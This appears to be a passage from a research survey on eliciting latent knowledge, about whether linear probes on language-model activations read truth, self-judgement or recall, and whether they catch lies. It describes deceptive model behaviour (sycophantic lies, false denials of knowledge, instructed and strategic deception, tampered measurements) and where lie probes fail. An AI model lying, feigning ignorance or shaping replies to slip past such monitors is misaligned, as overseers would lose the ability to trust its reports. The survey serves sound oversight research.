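A likely explanation is that the two directions overlap in real models, unlike in the invented example. This limits what the result shows about other probes. Logistic regression, unlike a difference of means, can cancel an overlapping feature, so it might rank the conflict cases better if its training data included enough of them. Lu did not test nonlinear probes or ones adapted to the task. In an analysis of all four types that compared answers to the same question, the correctness direction's score did rise with correctness in every transfer, but it rose more with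 self-judgement.

The sample also includes only confident judgements on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it cannot show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use. Some of the judgements were also poor. For example, Llama-3.1-8B rejected two thirds of the right answers about movies in its sample.

### Whether following the model is good news

Lu's result is bad for hallucination detection, because a confident mistake is the error a user most needs a detector to catch, but it might be welcome for ELK. Lu fitted the directions to labels, and where the model disagreed with the labels, the directions tended to follow the model. An overseer whose labels are sometimes wrong would want this from a readout of a better-informed model. The tendency lowered accuracy in Lu's experiment because the labels were right and the model was wrong, but it would raise accuracy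 if the model were right and the labels wrong. The result is also some evidence against the fear that fitting to an overseer's labels must produce a readout of what the overseer believes.

A model's judgement of its own report is also an output, so the model could falsify it. A model that falsely reports that the diamond is safe would probably also answer "Yes" when asked whether its report is correct. A probe that predicts this "Yes" will support the false report, and the overseers will learn no more from it than from asking the model.

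Lu's study uses hidden states from before the question about belief, so the direction might reflect an assessment the model makes before deciding what to say. That assessment could stay accurate even if the model lies. But Lu's models had no reason to misreport, so their private assessments and stated judgements presumably agreed, and the experiment could not show which of the two the direction follows. Lu suggests that the judgements may draw on evidence for the answer, on familiarity or fluency, or on a general policy of saying yes or no. The signal may also reflect commitment to an answer already given, which would be the worst case for ELK because the score would then favor whatever the model has just said. Testing a model that has a reason to mislead a rival but not an ally would help separate these possibilities, because its statements would change with the listener while its knowledge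 stayed the same.

### Recall without truth

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the subject. For example, a model that has learned to associate Barack Obama with Chicago may correctly answer that he studied there and wrongly answer that he was born there, computing both answers in much the same way. The computation looks different when the model knows nothing about a person named Brenda Johnston and guesses that she was born in Portland.

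To tell the two kinds of error apart, they had models complete 12,293 factual prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the attention connections that carry information about the subject to later tokens, and measured how much the next-word probabilities changed. They called an error "associated" if the change was larger than the average for right answers, meaning that the error relied on what the model had learned about the subject. They called the rest "unassociated". LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

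The table shows how well several detectors told each kind of error from right answers, as AUROCs.

| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the subject's last token | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
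| Wikipedia page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The probes were good at detecting when the model had nothing to recall, but page views were nearly as good and need no access to the model. A detector's overall AUROC thus depends heavily on the mix of errors in the benchmark. For the least popular subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated ones. For the most popular subjects, which people are most likely to ask about, the figures were 34% and 14%, so associated errors made up nearly a third of the mistakes.

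Associated errors resemble right answers partly by definition, because they are selected for relying on the subject. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention measurements, but they also found the resemblance when they altered hidden states elsewhere in the network. They found further evidence when they fine-tuned LLaMA to refuse the prompts behind one kind of error while still answering those it got right. It learned to refuse 82% of unseen prompts that had led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those behind associated ones. Still, the best probe's 0.69 is well above chance, so the activations it read contained some information about correctness beyond recall.

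A probe that misses an associated error may still be reading the model's belief correctly. If the model represents Chicago as Obama's birthplace, an honest report of its belief would be Chicago. But the recall signal would also be strong if the model had retrieved Chicago by association while another part of its computation favored Honolulu, and this is the case where an overseer needs help.

Associated errors may often be the same answers that Lu's models wrongly endorsed. But Cheang and colleagues did not ask their models to judge their own answers, and Lu did not measure reliance on the subject, so it remains unclear whether the two studies found the same signal.

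### Verdicts that do not depend on the question

Blocking attention can also show what a probe's prediction depends on. In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations in 12 models with up to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions. They then stopped information in each question's key words from reaching later tokens, and checked whether the probe's prediction changed. In a question asking for the capital of South Carolina, for example, the key words are "South Carolina" and "capital". They called the predictions that changed "question-anchored" and the rest "answer-anchored".

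For the answer-anchored verdicts, they then deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone, and the probe's output hardly changed. These verdicts were more common for obscure subjects and for questions on which the model was less accurate. Question-anchored verdicts were more common for popular subjects, where the model more often had the knowledge to answer.

Whether "Columbia" is correct depends on which state the question names, so a probe that gives the same verdict without the question is probably not comparing the answer with a remembered fact. It may be responding to vague wording or an odd combination of claims, which a careful reader could also notice. Question-anchored verdicts are more promising for ELK but not necessarily about truth, since the recall signal that Cheang and colleagues describe also depends on the question.

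Some of the figures are evidence against a simple self-judgement account. For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.58, no better than guessing on most datasets, while a plain probe reached 0.70 to 0.89. The probes must have read something other than what the models would say about their answers. The comparison is slightly biased against self-judgement, because these base models lacked the instruction training that Lu's models had and may have handled the question badly.

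Hallucination researchers can use the distinction even if it doesn't settle what the score means. Luo and colleagues trained a second probe to predict which kind of verdict applied, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.93 on three of the models. They used its output to strengthen or weaken the answer's attention to the question, which raised Llama-3-8B's detection AUROC on one dataset from 0.70 to 0.79.

### Alice's opinion

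The possibility that a probe reports somebody else's opinion came up early, when Farquhar and colleagues found in 2023 that unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion of a movie review instead of its sentiment. Besides showing that any yes-or-no property can satisfy the CCS loss, they proved a second theorem, which starts from a probe that somebody has already fitted. Choose any property, and find the questions on which the probe's answers disagree with it. On those questions, replace each output p with 1 − p, so that 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "No" become 0.1 and 0.9. The new probe reports the chosen property on every question, and its loss is the same as before. (The proof uses a corrected loss that treats 0 and 1 symmetrically.)

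Both texts in a contrast pair in the Alice experiment contain her opinion, so a probe that detected only the opinion would give them the same probability and have a high loss. To have a low loss, the probe must respond to whether the last word, "positive" or "negative", matches the one in Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues concede that it may therefore have detected only that the two words were the same, without any representation of what Alice believes.

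Another of their experiments avoids this problem because the prompt never gives Alice's opinion of the text in question. The task was to identify the topic of a short text. In the worked examples, Alice always got companies wrong because she dislikes capitalism, but she got other topics right. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, gave the wrong answer that Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Other unsupervised methods mostly still identified companies correctly, so the evidence that probes pick up an unstated opinion is weaker than the evidence that they pick up a stated one.

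Farquhar and colleagues also reject Burns's hope that models contain few truth-like features, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many political groups, cultures and famous people believe. These beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. Later work has not solved this problem. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tried combining several probes, and also pairing unsupervised methods with easy-to-hard generalization. These approaches sometimes helped, but no method reliably did well on all three of the paper's challenges.

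Correctness labels solve the simplest version of the problem. Alice's stated opinions were random, so a probe that followed them would fit the labels badly, and Farquhar and colleagues report that logistic regression with labels worked well in all their experiments. But a probe that followed the opinions of someone who is usually right would fit most of the labels, so labels don't rule it out in the same way.

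### Two philosophers' objections

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, objected to both supervised and unsupervised probes. They first tested Azaria and Mitchell's method on LLaMA-30B by adding "not" to some of the statements. The probes labelled 81% to 83% of the original scientific statements correctly, but only 37% to 41% of the negated ones. Accuracy so far below half suggests that the "not" had little effect on the probes' output. Training on the original scientific statements and on negated statements about companies raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to between 53% and 60%.

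CCS did no better. Its probes reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time, and most had learned which sentences contained a negation. At the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Burns and colleagues' normalization should have hidden this difference but did not.

These failures look fixable. Levinstein and Herrmann agree that more varied training data and better normalization would probably help. Lu cites *Probing the Geometry of Truth* as evidence that some later truth directions generalize to logical transformations of a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann's conceptual objections are harder to answer.

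Researchers can label only clear and settled statements, and on those, truth coincides with many other properties, such as "true and easy to verify online" or "believed by most Westerners". Better data can rule out some of these properties, but not all, because the statements that would separate them from truth are often ones that nobody can label with confidence. Consistency requirements do not rule out the rest. For any statement x and any property P, the probability that x is true and has P, plus the probability that x is false or lacks P, is 1. A probe for "true and commonly believed" can therefore be as consistent as a probe for truth.

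Levinstein and Herrmann also object that a probe's accuracy may not reflect the model's beliefs. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster makes excellent predictions by reversing the uncle's advice, but the uncle still believes his original forecasts and invests according to them. Similarly, training optimizes a probe for correct outputs, whether or not the model uses the information in the same way. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore endorse the philosopher Harding's requirement that the system use a representation for its task. Harding also requires that the representation carry information about the property it represents and be capable of being wrong.

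They do not conclude that language models lack beliefs. Tracking the truth may well help a model to predict text, they argue, so the matter is largely empirical. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, followed up with conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested four of them:

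- **Accuracy:** large models' activations tracked truth strongly.
- **Use:** pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changed the model's later behavior.
- **Coherence:** the probes' outputs were moderately consistent with one another.
- **Uniformity:** training on varied data gave directions that held across subjects.

This is a fair reply to the uncle objection, because the model plausibly uses a direction that changes its behavior. But it is less useful for distinguishing belief from endorsement, because a direction for "I would say yes to this" could also track truth fairly well, affect behavior and hold across subjects. Lu did not test whether pushing activations along the self-judgement direction changes the models' behavior.

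### Conflict cases as a routine check

Conflict cases can settle some of these disputes with little extra work. Lu needed eight answers to each question and one extra yes-or-no question about each selected answer, so anyone with a labelled set and access to activations can repeat the test. The researcher names a rival meaning, finds examples on which it predicts the opposite ranking, and reports the AUROC on those examples separately. Cheang and colleagues similarly recommend reporting separate results for associated and unassociated errors. These differences are hard to see in an overall AUROC because most examples in a benchmark fit every meaning.

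Each test addresses only the rival explanation it was designed for. Lu's test cannot exclude recall, and peer-model checks are better suited to finding signals that any model could get from the question. Conflict cases can also be scarce. When Lu replaced "Yes" and "No" with neutral symbols, the MMLU conflict sets contained only 13 correct answers that the model had rejected for Llama-3.1-8B and only 4 for OLMo-3-7B, too few for a firm conclusion.

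Lu's cases are limited as evidence for ELK because the model's stated judgement conflicts with an answer key that the researcher already had. To find out whether a probe reads knowledge or only endorsement, researchers need a model that knows one answer, gives another and defends it when asked.

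## Whether a probe fitted on errors also detects lies

Most researchers in this area count a model as lying if it knows one answer and gives another. *Did you lie?* counts a false statement as a lie if the model believes it is false and knows this in the context where it makes the statement. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, take a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when nothing pressures it to lie. A hallucination is then not a lie, because the model has no better answer to withhold. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticizes most earlier work for conflating hallucination with intentional deception.

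Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers "Sydney".

| Case | What the model represents | Why it says "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Sydney, or no definite answer | It has nothing better to say |
| Lie | Canberra | It has an instruction or incentive to mislead |
| Sycophantic agreement | Canberra, unless the user has persuaded it | The user said so first |

All three replies are wrong according to the answer key, but the activations behind them should differ. A probe that reads the model's belief should catch the lie and miss the honest error, while a probe that detects missing knowledge should do the reverse, because a liar has the knowledge. The case for reusing hallucination probes on lies therefore depends on whether one truth direction works for all three.

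### Transfer between ordinary questions

A probe should transfer more easily from one subject to another than from errors to lies, but even transfer between subjects often fails. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) fitted correctness probes to a model's own answers on seven sets of questions, ranging from trivia and biology to arithmetic. Probes transferred among the sets that test recall of general facts, but probes fitted on biology or mathematics mostly worked only on their own subject.

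The directions also differed. On Qwen2.5-7B, most pairs of directions had a cosine below 0.5, though the pair from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge sets, was above 0.7. "Orthogonal" is a strong word for this, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Pairs with a higher cosine transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59.

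Azizian and colleagues also fitted probes on several tasks at once. A probe fitted on six sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe fitted on the seventh alone, and so did the best weighted combination of the six separate directions. But a single probe fitted on all seven sets did only slightly worse than the seven probes fitted on one set each. A probe made by adding up those seven probes' weight vectors did about as well as the joint probe. Adding works when the directions barely interfere with one another, so the joint probe may combine seven separate detectors rather than detect something the tasks share.

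*Probing the Geometry of Truth* is more encouraging, and presents its results as a sign that probes may be a promising approach to ELK. Its probes were trained on short affirmative statements about six topics and tested on the negated versions, a test that probes had failed in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments. They failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, five for Llama-3.1-70B, and all six for the instruction-tuned 70B model. This suggests that some of the earlier failures came from weak models rather than from the method. On the 8B model, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on answers to questions. However, the paper sets a low bar, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as success.

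Better training data can also help. Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, worried that probes pick up shortcuts such as answer length. They appended "True" or "False" to each of a model's answers and trained the probe to predict whether that word was the right verdict. A correct answer followed by "True" gets the label 1, and the same answer followed by "False" gets 0. Each answer appears equally often with each label, so its length alone doesn't predict the label.

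Bhandari and colleagues fitted small neural networks this way on TriviaQA answers from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval, another question set, and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. Training this way beat training on ordinary correctness labels in five of six comparisons. The largest gain was on PopQA with Gemma-2-2B, from 0.54 to 0.65. The scheme may not remove every shortcut, because a neural network can combine features. If long answers tend to be right, it could learn to match "True" with long answers and "False" with short ones. They acknowledge this possibility.

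Azizian's and Bhandari's groups trained their probes on the models' own errors, as a practical hallucination detector would be trained, but neither group tested them on lies. The signal that carries over between subjects may also be the model's self-judgement, since that was the part that transferred in Lu's experiments.

### Why perpendicular probes can share a direction

Two probes can have low cosine similarity even if the model has a common truth direction. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is 1 if the text is true, the second is 1 if the text does what the prompt asked for, and each is −1 otherwise. One set of examples contains statements that follow a request for a fact. The other contains replies to an instruction to lie, so the honest replies disobey. The table shows the scores from three difference-of-means probes.

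| Text | Activation | Probe fitted on statements, (2, 2) | Probe fitted on replies, (2, −2) | Probe fitted on both, (2, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 1) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| False statement | (−1, −1) | −4 | 0 | −2 |
| Honest reply | (1, −1) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Lie | (−1, 1) | 0 | −4 | −2 |

The first two probes are at right angles, and each is useless on the other's examples. The first number alone separates true from false in both sets, and fitting a probe on both sets recovers it. Each of the first two probes mixed truth with obedience because its own data gave no way to tell them apart.

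Cosine can also be low because of dimensions that hardly matter. Take two probes with weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3), and activations whose first number has a variance of 100 while the other two have a variance of 0.01. The cosine is 0.1, but both scores depend almost entirely on the first number, so the probes agree about nearly every example. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, correct for this with a measure called Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

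cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the two weight vectors and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. In the example it is 0.999.

In their experiments, the corrected measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine. The activations of their 70-billion-parameter model have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so probes can differ in many irrelevant ways. The measure is of limited use for predicting transfer in advance, because it compares a probe with one fitted on the target examples, and anyone who can fit that second probe already has the labels.

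### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying and colleagues used these tools in the broadest of these tests of whether truth directions are shared. They collected statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as that a triangle has three sides;
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water;
- logical, such as that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional, such as that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor; and
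- ethical, where the model judges whether an action is wrong.

There were about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds and 4,000 short ethical examples. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

They then built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions and recorded its answers. They asked again after adding an invented biography of the user, such as a Berkeley mathematics PhD who believes the answer is A. The model switched to the user's answer 8.5% of the time. They paired each such reply with one where the same user instead favored the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both replies, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting agreement.

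In the other set, expectation-inverted lying, Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects falsehoods, so Ying and colleagues count the true statements as lies.

Probes had AUROCs above 0.95 on the kind of example they were fitted on. A probe fitted on any one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some earlier tests of deception in which lying would help the model achieve a goal. But on both new kinds of lying, the AUROC was about 0.55, hardly better than guessing. When Ying and colleagues fitted one probe on all the data, it did about as well on each set as the best specialized probe.

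The sycophancy result is more troubling for reusing probes. The expert may sometimes have persuaded the model, which switched less often when it had been confident, but the results were similar when the data was restricted to confident answers or to correct ones. A probe fitted on the sycophantic replies could detect them almost perfectly, so the activations still contained something that distinguished the abandoned answer from the adopted one, and the probes fitted on plain facts missed it.

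The probes' failure on expectation-inverted lies is harder to interpret because the labels are the reverse of literal truth. A probe that still tracked literal truth would score near 0 on this set, and one that tracked honesty towards the user would score near 1. A score of 0.55 suggests that the probes did neither reliably once the model was playing a dishonest person. The joint probe's success is also hard to interpret, because the probe gave high scores to true statements in one context and to false statements in another. It therefore cannot be tracking literal truth, which is what an overseer asking about the diamond wants to know.

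Ying and colleagues conclude that some directions are more general than others. They extracted several perpendicular directions that each worked on all their datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing these shared directions, they found others that worked for only one kind of example and were near chance on the rest. This reconciles much of the earlier disagreement, because a shared direction can exist even when a probe fitted on one task doesn't find it.

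It is less clear that the model itself uses the general direction. On factual questions, pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along most of the specialized directions slightly strengthened its preference for right answers over wrong ones, while pushing them along the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues suggest that a probe may build the general direction by adding up specialized ones, much as Azizian and colleagues' joint probe seemed to do. Such a probe could still be a good monitor for the kinds of lie in its training data, but there would be little reason to expect it to recognize a new kind.

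Post-training, which turns a text-predicting model into an assistant, seems to make fact probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. Probes fitted on four of the five kinds of truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on these lies in the base versions of Llama's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models. In the chat versions, which are the ones people talk to, the figures were 0.59 and 0.62. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights.

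### What joint fitting requires

Joint fitting recovers good performance only if researchers have labelled examples of the lies in question. Without them, fitting on varied data may still help somewhat. Ying and colleagues cite *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Junteng Liu and others (2024), in which probes fitted on more than 40 datasets transferred well to new tasks. But those were ordinary tasks, and Ying and colleagues warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

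Some lies are harder to label than others. A researcher could label sycophantic lies by comparing the model's answers with and without a stated user opinion, even on questions only the model can answer. This works because the model has no reason to mislead a user who expresses no opinion. A model that lies about the diamond for its own purposes would lie both times, so comparing its answers would not expose the lie.

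*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe fitted only on honest examples may not track the truth. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit is also the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe fitted on those conversations could be tracking either. On an instructed Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every held-out ally conversation correctly, but with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other 0.080. On an instructed Qwen2.5-14B, a probe fitted only on ally conversations scored 0.019, while one fitted on both kinds scored 1.000.

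A probe with an AUROC near 0 still separates the two answers, so the activations still contain information about the truth. But an overseer who has never seen a labelled lie doesn't know whether to reverse the score. Jayabahu's game also states the bit in the prompt, so the successful probe may be detecting a retained copy of the text rather than anything the model worked out.

Even a probe fitted on one kind of lie may not detect another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) fitted probes on labelled deception and tested them on four sets of lies by the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-3.1. At the deeper of two layers, the logistic regression probes had AUROCs ranging from 0.13 to 0.84. Probes fitted on half of each target set and read after a follow-up question about deception scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the other half.

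The lowest score, 0.13, came from lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Al Zami and colleagues report that in their main model, Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this set were denials of knowledge, often in the same words as an honest denial. These are difficult to detect because they differ from honest denials only in whether the model knows the answer. Missing knowledge suggests hallucination in an ordinary answer but honesty in a denial, so a hallucination probe that detects missing knowledge would presumably rate the lies as the safest replies.

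That also suggests a way to reuse the signal. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and put the same written denial after each. They used the difference between the two sets' average activations as a "knowledge direction", which required no examples of the model lying. Among replies with identical wording, this direction separated lies from honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third. A signal of the kind hallucination researchers study can therefore help detect one sort of lie, but only after someone has worked out what knowing the answer implies about whether that reply is honest.

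### The favorable case

The best-known success in detecting lies with probes comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they fitted probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where a model deceived without being told to. The probes transferred from instructed lies to lies that serve a goal, with AUROCs that Jayabahu gives as 0.96 to 0.999.

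The headline result for catching lies at a fixed threshold has held up less well. The original paper reported that its probes caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. *Did you lie?* replicated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2% but did not affect the AUROCs.

The training data matter more for whether a probe can be reused. One probe learned only to distinguish instructions to be honest from instructions to be dishonest, using Azaria and Mitchell's true statements, so its training data contained no factual errors. Another learned from short role-play scenarios in which a character had a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. So the strongest evidence that linear probes can detect lies comes from probes trained on data about honesty and deception, and it does not show whether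 a probe fitted on errors would also detect them.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tests that more directly. Its false replies come from a model playing characters, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, who contradict what the model says as an ordinary assistant. In one version of the test, the true replies follow the ordinary assistant's prompt and the false ones follow the character's, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In a stricter version, both follow the character's prompt. A separate obedience test specifies an answer format and pairs a correct answer in the wrong format with an incorrect answer in the right format. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

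| What the probe was fitted on | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements on their own | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| The same statements as an assistant's replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Similar replies, plus right and wrong answers after an instruction to be wrong | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
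| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |

The second row is the most encouraging result here for reusing truth probes. The probe was fitted only on simple statements about cities and Spanish translations, yet it beat both of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes under the stricter test. However, its 0.105 on the obedience test shows that it also responded strongly to whether a reply did what the prompt asked. In that test, obedience evidently affected its score more than truth did.

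The third probe came from *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. The added examples break the link between truth and obedience, and labelling them requires only elementary facts, so an overseer could make more without ever catching a model in a lie. On two Gemma models, this probe also stayed above 0.900 in both versions of the character test. Its perfect score on the obedience test is less impressive because the researchers designed the training data with that problem in mind. They also expect that other confounding features remain. The characters in their test openly contradict well-known facts, whereas a model protecting a secret would have strong reason to make its reply resemble an honest one.

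### Components that sycophancy and lying share

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, finds that many of the same parts of a model handle both sycophancy and other falsehoods, whereas Ying's results make the two look different. The study concerns attention heads, the components that move information from one position in a text to another. Pandey measured how much each head's output changed when a claim was false instead of true. One set of prompts asked the model to judge a claim, and another had a user state a belief and ask whether it was correct. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the most responsive heads were the same for both sets, with a median of 67%. Chance would give an overlap of about one head. In seven models, heads that responded to an instruction to lie also overlapped with the sycophancy heads.

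The same heads can still write different directions for different tasks. When Pandey used matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, many of the same heads responded, but the resulting direction was nearly perpendicular to the one for factual falsehood. For sycophancy and factual falsehood, the directions that individual heads wrote had cosine similarities of 0.43 to 0.81. A probe fitted on the sycophancy prompts detected false claims with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on three models, but only 0.61 on the smallest. Pandey thinks a monitor in real use would need about 0.9 with few false alarms.

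These figures are well above Ying's 0.55, and the two studies probably measured different things. Pandey calls one task "factual lying", but it only requires the model to judge whether a claim is true. Pandey takes the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model replies, and the sycophancy direction separates cases where the user is wrong from cases where the user is right, regardless of what the model then says. Transfer between these tasks shows that the model represents a false claim similarly whether or not a user endorses it. Ying and colleagues instead use activations from the model's reply to test whether the model has abandoned its answer.

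Pandey also switched off the shared heads. In Gemma-2-2B, this raised the rate of sycophantic agreement from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads thus help this model resist a mistaken user, but it can judge facts without them. In Qwen3-8B, however, switching them off reduced sycophancy by 61 percentage points.

Most of the heads were still shared after training that changed behavior a great deal. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but agrees with mistaken users about a tenth as often. Even so, 51 of its 72 most responsive heads were shared, compared with 57 in the older model. Pandey also trained two smaller models against sycophancy and found that probe transfer hardly changed. This does not contradict Ying's finding about post-training, which compares chat models with base models rather than with other chat models.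 The results are modestly encouraging for ELK, since a signal that the user is wrong can persist whether or not the model acts on it.

### Which kinds of transfer hold

Truth probes transfer better across subjects and wordings than across reasons for saying something false. A probe fitted on plain factual statements can work on fiction, on negated sentences in a capable model, and on the false claims of a character whose beliefs are obviously wrong. It does poorly when the model abandons its own answer to agree with an expert. Probes fitted on examples where the model was told to deceive detect some lies that serve a goal, but can score false denials of knowledge as more honest than true ones.

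The case for reusing hallucination probes in the strict sense, those fitted on a model's own mistakes, is weaker than the case for reusing truth probes in general. Most probes that successfully transferred to lies were fitted on statements the model could recognize as false, and a model usually cannot recognize its own mistakes in that way. The data behind hallucination probes are more useful than the probes themselves. An alignment researcher can take simple questions with settled answers, add instructions that reward the wrong answer, and fit a probe that relies less on whether the model is following instructions. Models trained to give false answers and deny it are a harder test for such a probe, because their prompts need not contain the cues that an instruction to lie would leave.

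## Tests in which the model knows what its overseers do not

Researchers test ELK on questions whose answers they know, because otherwise they could not grade the results. They hide some of the answers while fitting the probe and use those only for grading. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) relates this to "sandwiching", an earlier way of testing oversight. In sandwiching, the model knows more than the people supervising it but less than the experts who grade the outcome.

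These tests also need a model that has an answer but does not give it. Clear natural cases are scarce, so researchers usually create them, and each method leaves out part of the original problem.

### Models trained to err when Bob appears

Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of yes-no questions, with a correct label and a plausible wrong label for each question. In the addition set, for example, the wrong rule counts a sum as true only if its first digit is one too high, so 31 + 25 = 66 is true and 31 + 25 = 56 is false. They fine-tuned eight base models on each set, producing 96 "quirky" models trained to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow the wrong rule when "Bob" appeared.

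Each set also had a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in an addition problem. In the most demanding test, they fitted probes on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice in the prompt, then applied them to the hardest quarter with Bob. Alice's easy questions stand for what an overseer can check, and Bob's hard ones stand for cases where the overseer cannot check and the model's output is wrong. A probe fitted on Alice's questions could be tracking either the correct answer or the model's output, and testing it on Bob's questions, where the two differ, shows which.

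They measured success as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, which is the score of a probe fitted to Bob's wrong answers, averaged 0.53. The ceiling, which is the score of one fitted to Alice's correct answers, averaged 0.87. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. The models had kept nearly all the relevant information, since a probe fitted with correct labels on Bob's questions had an AUROC of 0.862, against 0.867 for Alice's.

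The choice of layer mattered a great deal. Probes on middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the type of question used for training. An overseer could apply this rule without Bob's answers, but Mallen and colleagues adopted it partly because they had seen middle layers transfer better, which they could only discover with an answer key.

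CCS recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions. Because CCS needs no labels, it can also be fitted on all the questions, but this reduced the recovery to 15%. Another approach worked better without any examples of Bob. It modeled normal activations on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones, which distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. Such an alarm could warn the vault's owners that something is wrong, but it would not show whether the diamond is there.

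A quirky model errs in response to a name, not in order to mislead anyone, and its fine-tuning includes correct answers as well as Bob's errors. The results also depend on how the researchers made the model. The best method recovered 76% of the gap when they changed the weights through small added components and 69% when they fine-tuned all the weights. For one model, mixing many wordings of the questions lowered the average recovery across methods from 63% to 41%.

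### Tampering with the measurements

Quirky models also lack the misleading evidence that makes the SmartVault difficult. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had already introduced four datasets built around such evidence. One consists of short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" alter a vault containing a diamond. Three measurements then check the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and overwrites the code behind the other two measurements. The robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements still indicate that it is there.

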